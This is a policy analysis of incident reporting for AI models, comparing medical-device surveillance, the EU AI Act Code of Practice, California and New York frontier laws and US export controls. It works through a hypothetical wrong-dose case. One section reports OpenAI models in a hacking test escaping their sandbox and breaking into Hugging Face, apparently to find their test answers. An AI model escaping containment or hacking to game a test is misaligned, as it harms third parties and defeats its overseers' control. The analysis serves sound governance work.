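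The regulation also requires manufacturers to report trends in problems that are not serious incidents on their own. Suppose a heart monitor's technical file predicts one false alarm in every thousand hours, and the rate rises to five. No single alarm has hurt anybody, but nurses may start to ignore the monitor. The manufacturer would have to report the rise if it were statistically significant and could upset the balance between the device's benefits and risks. The manufacturer must set out the statistical method and the observation period in its surveillance plan.

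The EU regulation gives hospitals a weaker role than American rules do. Member states must encourage health professionals, users and patients to report suspected serious incidents, but the regulation's reporting articles do not require these groups to report, although national law may. An authority that receives such a report must inform the manufacturer, which must then either file its own report or explain why the incident was not serious. The authority can reject the explanation. A manufacturer that corrects a device must also send users a field safety notice that identifies the affected units and sets out what users should do.

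### How much harm goes unreported

Even a strict duty on manufacturers depends on a nurse or doctor noticing a problem and reporting it. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of several thousand health professionals. About 45% had encountered a harmful event involving a device, but only about 17% had ever reported one. Results varied widely between surveys, and the two percentages come from different sets of surveys, so dividing one by the other would not give a reliable reporting rate. If anything, the 17% overstates how reliably professionals report, because it would include a nurse who saw twenty events and reported one.

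Some hospital staff do not know where to report problems with devices. *Reporting adverse events related to medical devices* found that over 66% of the intensive-care nurses surveyed at a Saudi teaching hospital had experienced technical or use errors with devices, but only 2% could name the national reporting system. The Saudi regulator received 114 reports in 2017, while the FDA received more than 150,000 in 2007, a difference too large for population alone to explain.

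### AI-enabled devices in the US database

The FDA keeps device reports in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Software that is itself a medical device hardly appears in it. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* counted 5.1 million reports about all devices from 2015 to 2019, of which 215, about one in 24,000, concerned such software. There are fewer of these products than pumps and implants, and they may do less harm, but their faults are also easier to miss than a stopped pump, because a program that misreads a scan still produces a normal-looking result.

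Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, studied 823 AI-enabled devices and 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Just two of the devices, a system for identifying microbes and a home blood-sugar monitor, account for 63% of the reports. They write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98%, but their own breakdown contradicts this, because the four product types with the most reports make up only 82%.

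None of the 943 reports gives the location of the event, 30% omit the reporter's occupation and 32% omit the date. For almost a third of the cases, it is therefore impossible to tell from the database how long news of the problem took to arrive. Manufacturers had sometimes tried to learn more. DarioHealth, which makes the blood-sugar monitor, wrote that one user had refused to go through the problem with its staff. A duty to investigate achieves less when the user is a private person at home with no obligation to answer.

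Later work suggests that a lack of reports is poor evidence that a device is safe. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries for 903 AI-enabled devices. They found no reports or notices for 826 of them, but those 826 included 22 of the 43 devices that manufacturers recalled. The manufacturers may have found those faults through their own tests or through complaints too minor to report. The search matched records by device and company name, so it may also have missed some reports.

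The reports do seem to contain some information. Manufacturers recalled 17% of the devices that appeared only in MAUDE (6 of 36), compared with 3% of those that appeared in neither source. The European notices are a less fair test because manufacturers issue them when they correct a device, and the correction may itself be part of a recall.

Some faults would be missing from the database even if every doctor reported diligently. Babic and colleagues imagine a program that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. The prediction could have been reasonable for any single healthy patient, since it allows a 20% chance of being healthy, so no individual case would obviously call for a report. The error shows only when somebody compares predictions with diagnoses across the whole group.

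Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers also report every quarter on significant changes to the training data and to the conditions in which customers use the device. A manufacturer can describe its own changes without seeing a patient, but it may not know that a hospital has begun using the program on a different group of people.

### Why a count of reports is not a rate

The number of reports depends on three things: how often people use a device, how often a use causes harm, and how often somebody reports the harm. In symbols:

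R = N × h × r

Here R is the number of reports, N the number of uses, h the share of uses that cause harm and r the share of harmful events that somebody reports. MAUDE gives only R. A patient or regulator wants to know h, and calculating it also requires N and r.

A device with fewer reports of harm can be more dangerous than one with more. Suppose one device has 200 reports from ten million uses, another has 20 reports from 100,000 uses, and people report one harmful event in ten. The first device then caused 2,000 harmful events, or one in every 5,000 uses. The second caused 200, or one in every 500 uses, which makes it ten times as dangerous per use.

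Differences in the share of harms that get reported can mislead just as badly. Babic and colleagues point out that the two products with the most reports may have unusually diligent manufacturers. A rise in reports after a publicity campaign might also reflect better reporting rather than more harm.

The European periodic reports help estimate N because they include sales and, where practicable, frequency of use. In an ordered study, researchers can estimate h directly if they follow a known group of patients and check on all of them.

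API providers have an advantage over most device makers because they can count requests instead of estimating use from sales. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments ask the companies that run models for their total volume of use and a breakdown by industry. A regulator could combine these figures with incident reports, but it would still need an estimate of how many incidents go unreported. An open-weight developer has only download counts, which cannot substitute for N.

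### Third-party software and off-label use

Many medical devices contain software that the device maker did not write. US rules generally place the reporting duty on the maker of the finished device. A component maker counts as a manufacturer only if its component is itself a ready-to-use medical device. The developer of a general-purpose program therefore has no reporting duty under these rules merely because a device maker builds the program into a product.

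Suppose the dosing product based on GLM-5 counts as a medical device. The software firm that sells it would have to report a fatal dose and investigate the cause, even if the fault lay in Z.ai's original weights. Z.ai would have no duty to report. Giving the duty to the firm is a sensible starting point, because the firm chose the model, decided how to use it and has customers who can complain.

The investigation could stall when it reaches the model. The firm's duty to seek information covers the hospital and tests of the device, but the rules do not oblige Z.ai to explain how it trained GLM-5. A firm that buys access to a model can ask for such help in its contract, but one that downloaded the weights probably has no contract. It does have the exact file, though, and can run the fatal prompt again, whereas a firm that relied on an API might find that the provider had since replaced the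 model. In the European Union, manufacturers must inform the authorities before altering a device in a way that could affect the investigation, but a software supplier could make such a change without knowing that an investigation had begun.

The rules also cover companies between the original maker and the user. In the United States, a company counts as a manufacturer if it changes a device's packaging or labelling for distribution, or if it has another company build a device to its specifications. A similar rule for AI would make anyone who modifies a released model responsible for the modified version. This would work for an identifiable company, but less well for an anonymous account on a model hub.

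US reporting rules make no general exception for off-label use, which means using a device for a purpose other than the one on its label. A manufacturer must report a death or serious injury once it learns that its device may have contributed, and the rules expressly include cases of user error. A malfunction, however, is a failure to perform as intended, and the intended use is the one for which the manufacturer labels or markets the device. The manufacturer may therefore have nothing to report if a device performs badly in an off-label use but nobody is hurt.

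HeartFlow, whose software analyses blood flow to the heart, reported an injury after a patient received a false negative result. It later found that an analyst's mistake was to blame, not the software. Babic and colleagues consider "injury" the wrong label for this event. But a regulator has reason to want reports of user error, since a product that is easy to misuse may need a clearer screen or better instructions. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with recorded usage problems.

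A general-purpose model has no narrow intended use, so it is harder to say when it has malfunctioned. A product built on the model usually does have a narrow intended use. If GLM-5 is bad at calculating doses, it would be hard to call the model defective, but easy to call a dosing product built on it defective.

### Which features carry over to AI models

Device surveillance relies on several conditions that are easy to overlook because medicine has had them for so long. The table compares them with the situation for AI models.

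| Feature | Medical devices | Model behind an API | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed list of makers | Manufacturers register with the FDA | The company that runs the model is usually identifiable | The original developer is known, but modifiers may be anonymous |
| An identifiable product | A code for the model and often the batch or unit | The provider can record which version answered | Unaltered copies match the published file; derivatives need not carry any identifier |
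| Known recipients | Sales records, and tracking to the patient by order | Account holders, but not always the people behind them | Often no list at all |
| Professional users with a duty to report | Hospitals and other user facilities in the United States | Only where a law or contract creates the duty | Only where a law creates the duty |
| A known number of uses | Estimates, mostly from sales | A count of requests | Unknown |

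An API provider has, or could create, most of what the reporting system for medical devices needs. The largest gap is the lack of professional users who must report harm. A provider could write this duty into its contracts with businesses, or legislators could impose it, much as the EU's AI Act already requires some reporting of serious incidents. When users download a model's weights, nearly every part of such a system is weaker or missing.

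The device system also depends on users' willingness to report problems, which AI developers cannot always expect. A hospital wants its pumps to work, so it usually has reason to tell the manufacturer about a fault. A fraudster who uses a model to write convincing letters has no reason to report it, and the victim may never learn that a model was involved. Device surveillance is therefore a better guide to detecting accidents than to detecting deliberate misuse.

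Even if a regulated product contains an open model, its maker can have some of the means of learning about accidents that the model's developer lacks. The dosing firm has a name, a version number for its product and a list of customers. If the clinic counts as an outpatient facility rather than a doctor's office, US rules would require it to tell the firm about a serious injury within ten work days. The firm would then know more about that injury than Z.ai could learn by watching downloads or public forums. But the device reporting rules do not require the firm to tell Z.ai, so other companies that build on GLM-5 might never hear of the fault.

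## Which incidents can a developer report, and whom must it warn?

Under device law, Z.ai would learn of a fatal dose only if somebody chose to tell it. The European Union's code of practice for the most capable AI models partly addresses this by requiring developers to look for incidents as well as report them. California and New York also require incident reports, but a single death from bad medical advice would probably fall below their thresholds.

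### The EU Code of Practice

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting of the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The chapter covers models with "systemic risk", even if the developer publishes their weights. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first signatories in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, Meta refused to sign, and no large Chinese developer was on the first list. The law behind the Code, the AI Act, applies to all of them. Its Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, and a developer that has not signed the Code must show in another way that it complies. This duty began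 in August 2025, although models already on the market then have until August 2027. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

Measure 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to gather information after release about what their models can do, how they tend to behave and what effects they have, and to use it to judge whether the risks are still acceptable. The measure lists eleven example methods, which signatories must take into account but need not all adopt. At least eight of them require no access to anyone's prompts. For example, an open-weight developer can collect feedback from users, open an anonymous reporting channel, pay people who find flaws, and search public forums and known malware for signs of how people use the model. It cannot monitor the hidden reasoning of a model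 running on somebody else's computer, and the Code suggests that method only for models whose weights are not public.

Measure 9.1 also requires signatories to search specifically for serious incidents, by reviewing sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also make it easier for downstream modifiers, product makers, users and others to report incidents, by telling them about any direct channel to the developer or the authorities. A developer that only waits for complaints would therefore fall short of the Code, even if it passed on every complaint in time.

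Measure 9.2 lists what a report must contain, but a signatory has to provide this information only "to the best of their knowledge" and must record what it does not yet know. A developer can therefore report a death even if it has never seen the conversation that led to it. Signatories send reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where applicable.

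The deadlines in Measure 9.3 depend on the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

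Each period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. The signatory does not need proof that the model caused the harm, only a suspicion that this is reasonably likely. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, any material that shows the model's part in the events, and what the signatory has done and recommends. The signatory must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then submit a final report within 60 days. The final report must include a root cause analysis, with the inputs and outputs that led to the harm.

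The wording leaves some doubt about when awareness begins. Suppose a newspaper reports that a patient died after following advice from "an AI chatbot". A developer that reads the story does not yet know that its own model was involved, so the ten days have probably not started. But ignoring that lead would be hard to reconcile with the duty to review media reports.

### Makers and users of high-risk systems

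The AI Act also places duties on companies further down the supply chain that market "high-risk" systems, which include many uses of AI in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Article 72 requires these companies to actively collect data on how a system performs throughout its life, partly from the deployers that use it. Article 73 requires them to report a serious incident to a national authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

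Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the company that markets the system, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The EU's device regulation puts no such duty on hospitals, so Article 26 could give AI companies reports that device makers now receive only if hospitals volunteer them.

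These duties are not yet in effect. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 26 is in those sections. Articles 72 and 73 are in a later chapter, but they apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems are also delayed, so the two articles can hardly bind anyone sooner.

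The Omnibus also makes the AI Office solely responsible for supervising systems whose maker developed the underlying general-purpose model, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the office will receive serious incident reports. If Z.ai sold its own assistant in Europe, the office could compare faults in the assistant with faults in the model. But a report about another company's product built on GLM-5 would normally go to a national authority, which may not know that products elsewhere use the same weights.

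### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to bring it close to the Californian text, takes effect a year later. Both apply to "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that a company that only hosts, licenses or builds on another company's model is not a frontier developer. So neither AWS nor a clinic has a reporting duty for GLM-5 under the New York law.

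The laws require reports of "critical safety incidents". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines four kinds:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them without authorisation, and this results in death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than one billion dollars of damage, from a single incident in which a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.
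- Somebody loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The main difference between the two laws is the deadline.

| | EU Code | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) |
|---|---|---|---|
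| What starts the clock | Awareness of the model's involvement | Discovery of the incident | A finding that an incident occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief that it did |
| Normal deadline | 2 to 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Would one death from wrong advice count? | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |

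In both states, every reporting deadline starts only after the developer learns of a possible incident, so an open-weight developer could comply with both laws. But it may be unable to judge whether an incident qualifies. For example, the definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm that a model caused in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute. To apply this exclusion, the developer would have to know what the other software did. To judge a cyberattack, it would also need to know whether a person was supervising the model. The user has this information but may have strong reasons to withhold it.

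Two of the four kinds of incident would rarely arise once a model's weights are public. If a licence lets anyone copy and alter the model, it is hard to call doing so unauthorised. A downloaded model also runs outside its developer's monitoring, so it has little opportunity to deceive the developer to evade that monitoring. The laws therefore mostly require an open-weight developer to report catastrophes and losses of control that it learns about from other people.

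New York also lets a large developer argue that another person, company or factor was responsible for a harm. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes the governor's plan to let companies distinguish in their reports between what they controlled and what third parties controlled. This should make it easier to report an incident involving a modified model. Under the Act, developers with revenue above 500 million dollars face penalties of up to one million dollars for a first violation and three million for each later one. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but do not face these penalties.

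Both laws may change. The president has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and DWT regards these two as likely targets. But in November 2026 California published recommendations to expand incident reporting, require independent testing and let the state order a model's shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

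### The Hugging Face breach

An incident in July 2026 showed how much the threshold matters. OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off, in an environment meant to isolate them. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service connecting this environment to the outside, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to their test.

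Californian officials said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was presumably far below a billion dollars. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The Code lists cyberattacks among the breaches that signatories must report within five days. GovAI adds that the European rules do not require an independent investigation afterwards.

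Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test, even though OpenAI had trained the models, chosen the test and run it on its own network. An open-weight developer would be in a much worse position to make that connection if its model carried out a similar attack from a stranger's computer.

It is hard to tell how many reports companies have filed, because both states exempt incident reports from public records laws and will publish only anonymised totals. California's first totals are due on 1 January 2027, and New York's will follow from January 2028. GovAI observes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and victims. The public has so far learned very little from mandatory reports, but companies may still be following the law, since many incidents may fall below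 the reporting thresholds.

### A wrong dose, by three routes

Suppose the dosing product is a chatbot that nurses at a European clinic consult. On 1 March it recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug, and the patient dies. The clinic suspects the chatbot on 5 March and tells the software firm that sells it. If the product is a medical device, the firm has ten days to report the death under the device regulation, whichever route it used to get the model. If GLM-5 counts as a systemic-risk model and Z.ai follows the Code, the route determines when Z.ai must report and what it can say.

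**Z.ai's own API.** The firm writes to Z.ai on 12 March, so a first report is due by 22 March. With the time of the request and the firm's account name, Z.ai can look for the conversation in its logs. The prompt would normally include the firm's hidden instructions and any drug information its software had inserted. Z.ai might find, for example, that the wrong figure came from the firm's own database and the model only repeated it. Z.ai would have to ask the firm for the conversation if the firm had zero data retention, or if Z.ai deleted its logs after 30 days and the complaint arrived in April.

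The firm's contract is with a cloud reseller, AWS, so it complains to AWS on 12 March. AWS did not develop GLM-5 and has no duty under the Code to report incidents involving it. If AWS passes the complaint to Z.ai eight days later, Z.ai must report by 30 March. Z.ai can describe the harm and name the model, but it needs AWS or the firm to supply the prompt. If AWS does nothing and the firm doesn't contact Z.ai directly, Z.ai's reporting period never starts.

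**Downloaded weights.** The firm uses the programmer's medical derivative and has no contract with Z.ai. A journalist investigates the death and names GLM-5 in an article on 10 June. Z.ai finds the article that day during its media review, so its first report is due by 20 June, more than three months after the death. Z.ai can report the date, the harm and the name of the derivative, and say that it has not seen the conversation.

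| Route | First report due | What Z.ai can add from its own records | What it must get from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own API | 22 March | The prompt, the answer and the model version, if it still has the logs | What the nurse did, and the medical facts |
| Cloud reseller | 30 March, if AWS passes on the complaint | Its own tests of the model | The prompt and answer, the customer's settings and the medical facts |
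| Downloaded derivative | 20 June, if the press names the model | Its own tests of the original weights | The derivative, the prompt and almost everything else |

Even in the third case, Z.ai can help find the fault. If the firm shares the fatal prompt, Z.ai can run it many times on the original GLM-5. If the original almost always gives the right dose, the fault probably lies in the programmer's training or the firm's settings. If the original makes the same mistake, every product built on GLM-5 may have the fault.

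It is less clear who counts as the derivative's developer. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a downstream modifier as the developer of a new model if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Training on a small set of medical examples would use far less, so the programmer would not take over Z.ai's duties, even though the programmer may have caused the fault and knows more about it.

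In California or New York, Z.ai would probably have nothing to report by any of the three routes. The death did not involve stolen weights, a catastrophe as the laws define it, or deception of the developer. A regulator would have to read "loss of control" very broadly to include a wrong number in an answer.

### Warning the companies that use a model

If Z.ai finds that the original weights are at fault, other clinics need to know before they make the same mistake. The laws cover such warnings in much less detail than reports to governments. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, a developer must keep technical documentation up to date for companies that build on its model, and open-weight developers are exempt only if their model carries no systemic risk. Article 20 will require makers of high-risk systems to inform deployers when they correct a fault, but its application has been delayed. New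 York requires a developer to publish a report on the intended uses and restrictions of a new or substantially modified frontier model when it releases the model, including when it publishes the weights for others to copy. The New York law does not require the developer to warn deployers about a defect it discovers later.

Early proposals focused on what developers could do themselves. In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams proposed that developers prepare in advance to restrict particular users, remove a capability or withdraw a model. These corrections work only if the developer still controls access to the model. An API provider could fix the dosing error for every customer overnight, without any action by the clinics.

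An API provider can also make a product worse overnight. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) study undisclosed changes that affect how a system behaves. The provider may keep the same weights but alter a safety classifier, the hidden instructions or the rule for which model answers each request. If the software firm tested its product in January, a change in February could invalidate those tests without the firm knowing.

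Abraham and Bucknall scored nine API providers and seven companies that host other developers' models on 29 questions about version names, change logs, retirement policies and safety tests, plus four more questions for the hosts. The API providers earned about 44% of the available points on average, with OpenAI scoring highest and Meta lowest. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only five documented how to stay on a fixed version, and only two published a central list of the version each general name pointed to. DeepSeek, for example, had kept the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while changing the model behind it several times.

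Seven of the nine providers published numerical results from safety tests, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one tested. This also weakens incident reports, which must name the model involved, because a regulator can check that name only against the provider's own records.

One person did the study's scoring, although a co-author checked the evidence afterwards. The scores measure what providers disclose, not how often they make silent changes or how many of those changes do harm. Six of the nine providers also had terms that restricted or might discourage outside testing, which makes such changes harder to detect.

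Abraham and Bucknall propose that a provider should have to disclose a change to a system, or retest the system, if the change affects its capabilities, makes its behaviour drift or alters certain components. An API provider could meet this duty, because it makes the changes and can write to its account holders. But its message would go to the software firm, which would have to decide whether the change mattered for drug doses and, if so, warn the clinic.

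Downloaded weights, by contrast, do not change unless somebody replaces the file on the clinic's server, so the firm can rely on its January tests. But a repair will not reach the clinic unless somebody installs it, and a firm that downloaded a derivative may never see a public warning from Z.ai. A mailing list for security notices would help and cost little, though only people who care about such notices would join.

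Developers also warn each other. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other companies have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found few details of how the arrangement works. The arrangement covers risks to national security and public safety, so a fault that makes a model give wrong drug doses would probably fall outside it.

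### Telling the police about a dangerous user

A developer may also come across a person who seems likely to hurt somebody. Incident reports cannot deal with this case, because the harm has not happened yet and a regulator is the wrong recipient.

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, in western Canada, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported, citing the police. OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that an automated system had detected the account and human reviewers had then examined it. The reviewers found no "credible and imminent planning", OpenAI's threshold for contacting the police, so the company told no one about the account.

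OpenAI has since loosened the threshold. Its reviewers now recognise that someone planning violence may never mention a target, a method or a date to ChatGPT, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if it discovered it today. The company also promised to give the Canadian police a direct contact and to get better at detecting banned users who return. The killer had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police released the killer's name.

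According to the letter, OpenAI made some of these changes "several months" before writing it, so they may have been in place before the shooting. If they were, reviewing already banned accounts again might have led to a referral. The letter does not mention any such review.

A looser threshold will also produce more false alarms. Suppose that 100 of a service's 100 million users are planning an attack. A review process that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users would refer about 10,000 harmless people to the police. Fewer than one referral in a hundred would be correct. Many of the people wrongly referred would be writing crime fiction or in distress, and a visit from armed officers could do them serious harm. This risk is a reason to require careful human review and a high standard of evidence, but it does not justify having no duty to warn.

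CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, argues that the gap between OpenAI's promises and their implementation shows why enforceable legal duties are necessary. The incident laws in California and New York would not require a developer to report a user's violent conversations, because these are not a critical safety incident. Even for critical safety incidents, the laws' 24-hour rule applies only when the incident poses an imminent risk.

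A legal duty to refer alarming conversations to the police would make sense for a provider that runs its own consumer service, because it can detect them and contact the police, and an inspector could check how it handled a sample of alerts. If the conversations are in another company's app, the provider may know only that company's account, so it would usually have to alert the company or give the police an anonymous identifier. For an open-weight developer, the duty would have no effect unless a member of the public sent it evidence.

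### Do awareness triggers produce too few reports?

If developers must report only the incidents they are aware of, they will file few reports when they learn of few incidents. The usual reply is that deployers and users know about the incidents developers miss, so developers should open channels for complaints and the law should require deployers to use them.

The reply works only if reports of incidents reach the developer. In the reseller example, the clinic had to tell the firm, the firm had to tell AWS, and AWS had to tell Z.ai. If each passes on half of the incidents it knows about, Z.ai will learn of one in eight of those the clinic notices. A direct channel removes some of these steps. If the clinic could write to Z.ai itself, and did so for half of the incidents it noticed, Z.ai would hear of at least four times as many.

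To use such a channel, the clinic must know which model is inside the product. Software firms may not advertise this, and a firm that downloaded a derivative may not know which model it came from. The Code requires signatories to tell people about any direct channels, but it cannot make product makers publish the contact details. Requiring product makers to name the model and version in their documentation would take little effort and would make the Code's channels much more useful.

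The clinic also needs a reason to report. Article 26 will give it one in Europe, but only for high-risk systems and not before December 2027. California and New York let anyone report a critical safety incident, but the state offices don't have to review a report unless it comes from a developer. New York's office can pass reports on to other government bodies, but the Act does not require it to inform the developer. Requiring this would be a simple way to start the developer's reporting period, and European device authorities already have a similar duty to inform manufacturers.

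Together these measures could bring in many more reports of accidents at clinics, banks and other organisations that want their software to work. They would do much less to reveal deliberate misuse, because the people responsible have no reason to report it.

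## What does export control ask of sellers who cannot see the end use?

A company that exports a machine tool cannot watch how its customer uses it. The customer may be in a country where the company has no staff, and may make car parts for years and then centrifuge parts for a month. Governments have regulated such sales for decades, and unlike device regulators, they have had to assume that some customers will lie. Export control is therefore a closer precedent than device surveillance for the deliberate misuse of AI models.

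### When a sale needs a licence

The US Export Administration Regulations govern goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them.

An exporter first checks its product against a list kept by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which describes controlled items by their technical properties, such as a laser's power, and gives each an Export Control Classification Number. Whether a listed item needs a licence depends mainly on the country it is going to. A seller can follow this part of the rules without knowing the end use, because it knows its own product and the delivery address.

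An item that needs no licence under the list may still need one because of who will use it or what they will use it for. These controls are in Part 744 of the regulations and cover nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons, military intelligence services in certain countries and some supercomputers, among other things. Part 744 also contains the Entity List, which names organisations that exporters generally cannot supply without a licence. BIS added Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, in January 2025. The listing restricts what Z.ai can buy from American companies, but it does not stop Americans from downloading GLM-5.

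A seller can check whether a buyer is on the Entity List, but it cannot look up how the buyer will use an item. Some controls therefore depend on what the seller knows. For example, the nuclear control in *Title 15* of the Code of Federal Regulations applies if the exporter knows at the time of export that the customer will use the item "directly or indirectly" in certain nuclear activities.

If a seller does not know the end use, BIS can send it an "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes this as a confidential written notice that a specific company now needs a licence to export something. BIS may be acting on intelligence that no seller could obtain. Even if the goods are already in transit, the seller must stop until it has the licence. The seller can easily tell when the requirement applies, because the letter is addressed to it. The drawback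 is that outsiders may not know the letter exists.

### What counts as knowledge

Under BIS's definition, a seller knows of a circumstance if it is certain or nearly certain of it, or has "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS can infer this awareness if the seller consciously disregarded facts it knew or wilfully avoided learning the facts.

The definition of "knowledge" does not set a percentage for "high probability". BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed replacing that phrase with "more likely than not" and adding the standard of what a reasonable person would know. The current definition contains neither change. A seller who put the chance of misuse at 60% would clearly have had knowledge under the proposal, but today its lawyers could argue that 60% is not a "high probability".

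Under BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, a seller may rely on what the customer says, with no general duty to verify it, unless the seller comes across a "red flag", a fact that should make it suspicious. The seller must then ask about the end use, the end user and the destination, and decide whether the answers explain the suspicious fact. If they do not, it should either drop the sale or give BIS all the relevant information and wait.

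BIS lists 29 red flags and warns that there are others. Many concern orders that make no sense for the buyer, such as several sophisticated lasers for a small bakery. Others concern the customer's behaviour, such as offering cash for something very expensive, declining routine installation, or naming a freight company as the final destination. Several newer ones concern front companies. A seller should be suspicious if a new customer has the same senior managers as an organisation on the Entity List, or asks for a product that the seller designed for a customer now on the list.

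BIS also tells companies not to "self-blind." For instance, a company must not tell its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use a product. A policy of avoiding bad news is no defence, and BIS would usually treat it as a reason for a harsher penalty. What one employee knows can count as the company's knowledge, so failing to report suspicions to senior staff may also be self-blinding.

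Under these rules, sellers' obligations depend on what they know, and sellers must not avoid knowing. They generally have to investigate only once something looks wrong. The last red flag on the list is an exception. It requires an exporter that knows a foreign party has an owner on the Entity List to determine the size of that owner's stake or, if it can't, to get any licence BIS requires. BIS suspended that rule for a year in November 2025.

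An API provider under the same rules could not tell its reviewers to ignore abuse alerts. It would be less clear whether the provider could offer zero data retention. BIS forbids companies to cut off information that reaches them in the normal course of business, which would include prompts, but customers may have good privacy reasons for wanting their prompts deleted.

The standard requires much less of an open-weight developer. Someone who downloads GLM-5 does not state a purpose, decline an installation visit or offer cash, so Z.ai would rarely see a red flag.

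### The Cadence case

In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty to export violations and reached a settlement with BIS, at a total cost of $140 million. *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (Carlson, 2025) explains that the BIS settlement depended on what Cadence had reason to know.

BIS put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List in February 2015. Cadence went on supplying the university without a licence through a customer called Central South CAD Center (CSCC), whose address closely matched one on the university's campus. Different departments at Cadence each had some of the relevant information.

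| Department | What some of its staff knew or did |
|---|---|
| Sales | Sent CSCC's employees invitations and documents at university email addresses |
| Technical support | Installed CSCC's hardware at the university's sites |
| Finance | Found that CSCC had no internet presence and no discernible credit history |
| Legal | Knew that CSCC was related to Phytium, another front company |

American courts may combine what different employees knew and treat it as the company's knowledge, although they may not establish an intention to break the law in the same way. Cadence had only one export control officer through 2019, and the government did not allege that this person knew what employees in other departments knew.

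In January 2019 Cadence asked CSCC for a letter confirming that no forbidden user or use was involved. It also obtained assurances from Phytium, to which it transferred CSCC's hardware, software and technology after it stopped selling to CSCC. These steps did not reduce the penalty. Carlson warns that relying on a customer's own assurances when there are red flags is likely to make matters worse. The transfer to Phytium was a further violation, because a company may not deal in an item that it knows was exported illegally.

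The settlement also covered Cadence's failure to cut off several customers after BIS had put them on the Entity List. Gaps in Cadence's systems let them keep downloading its controlled software, even though the company knew who they were and could have blocked them. An AI developer that requires people to request access before they download a model could take on the same duty for new downloads.

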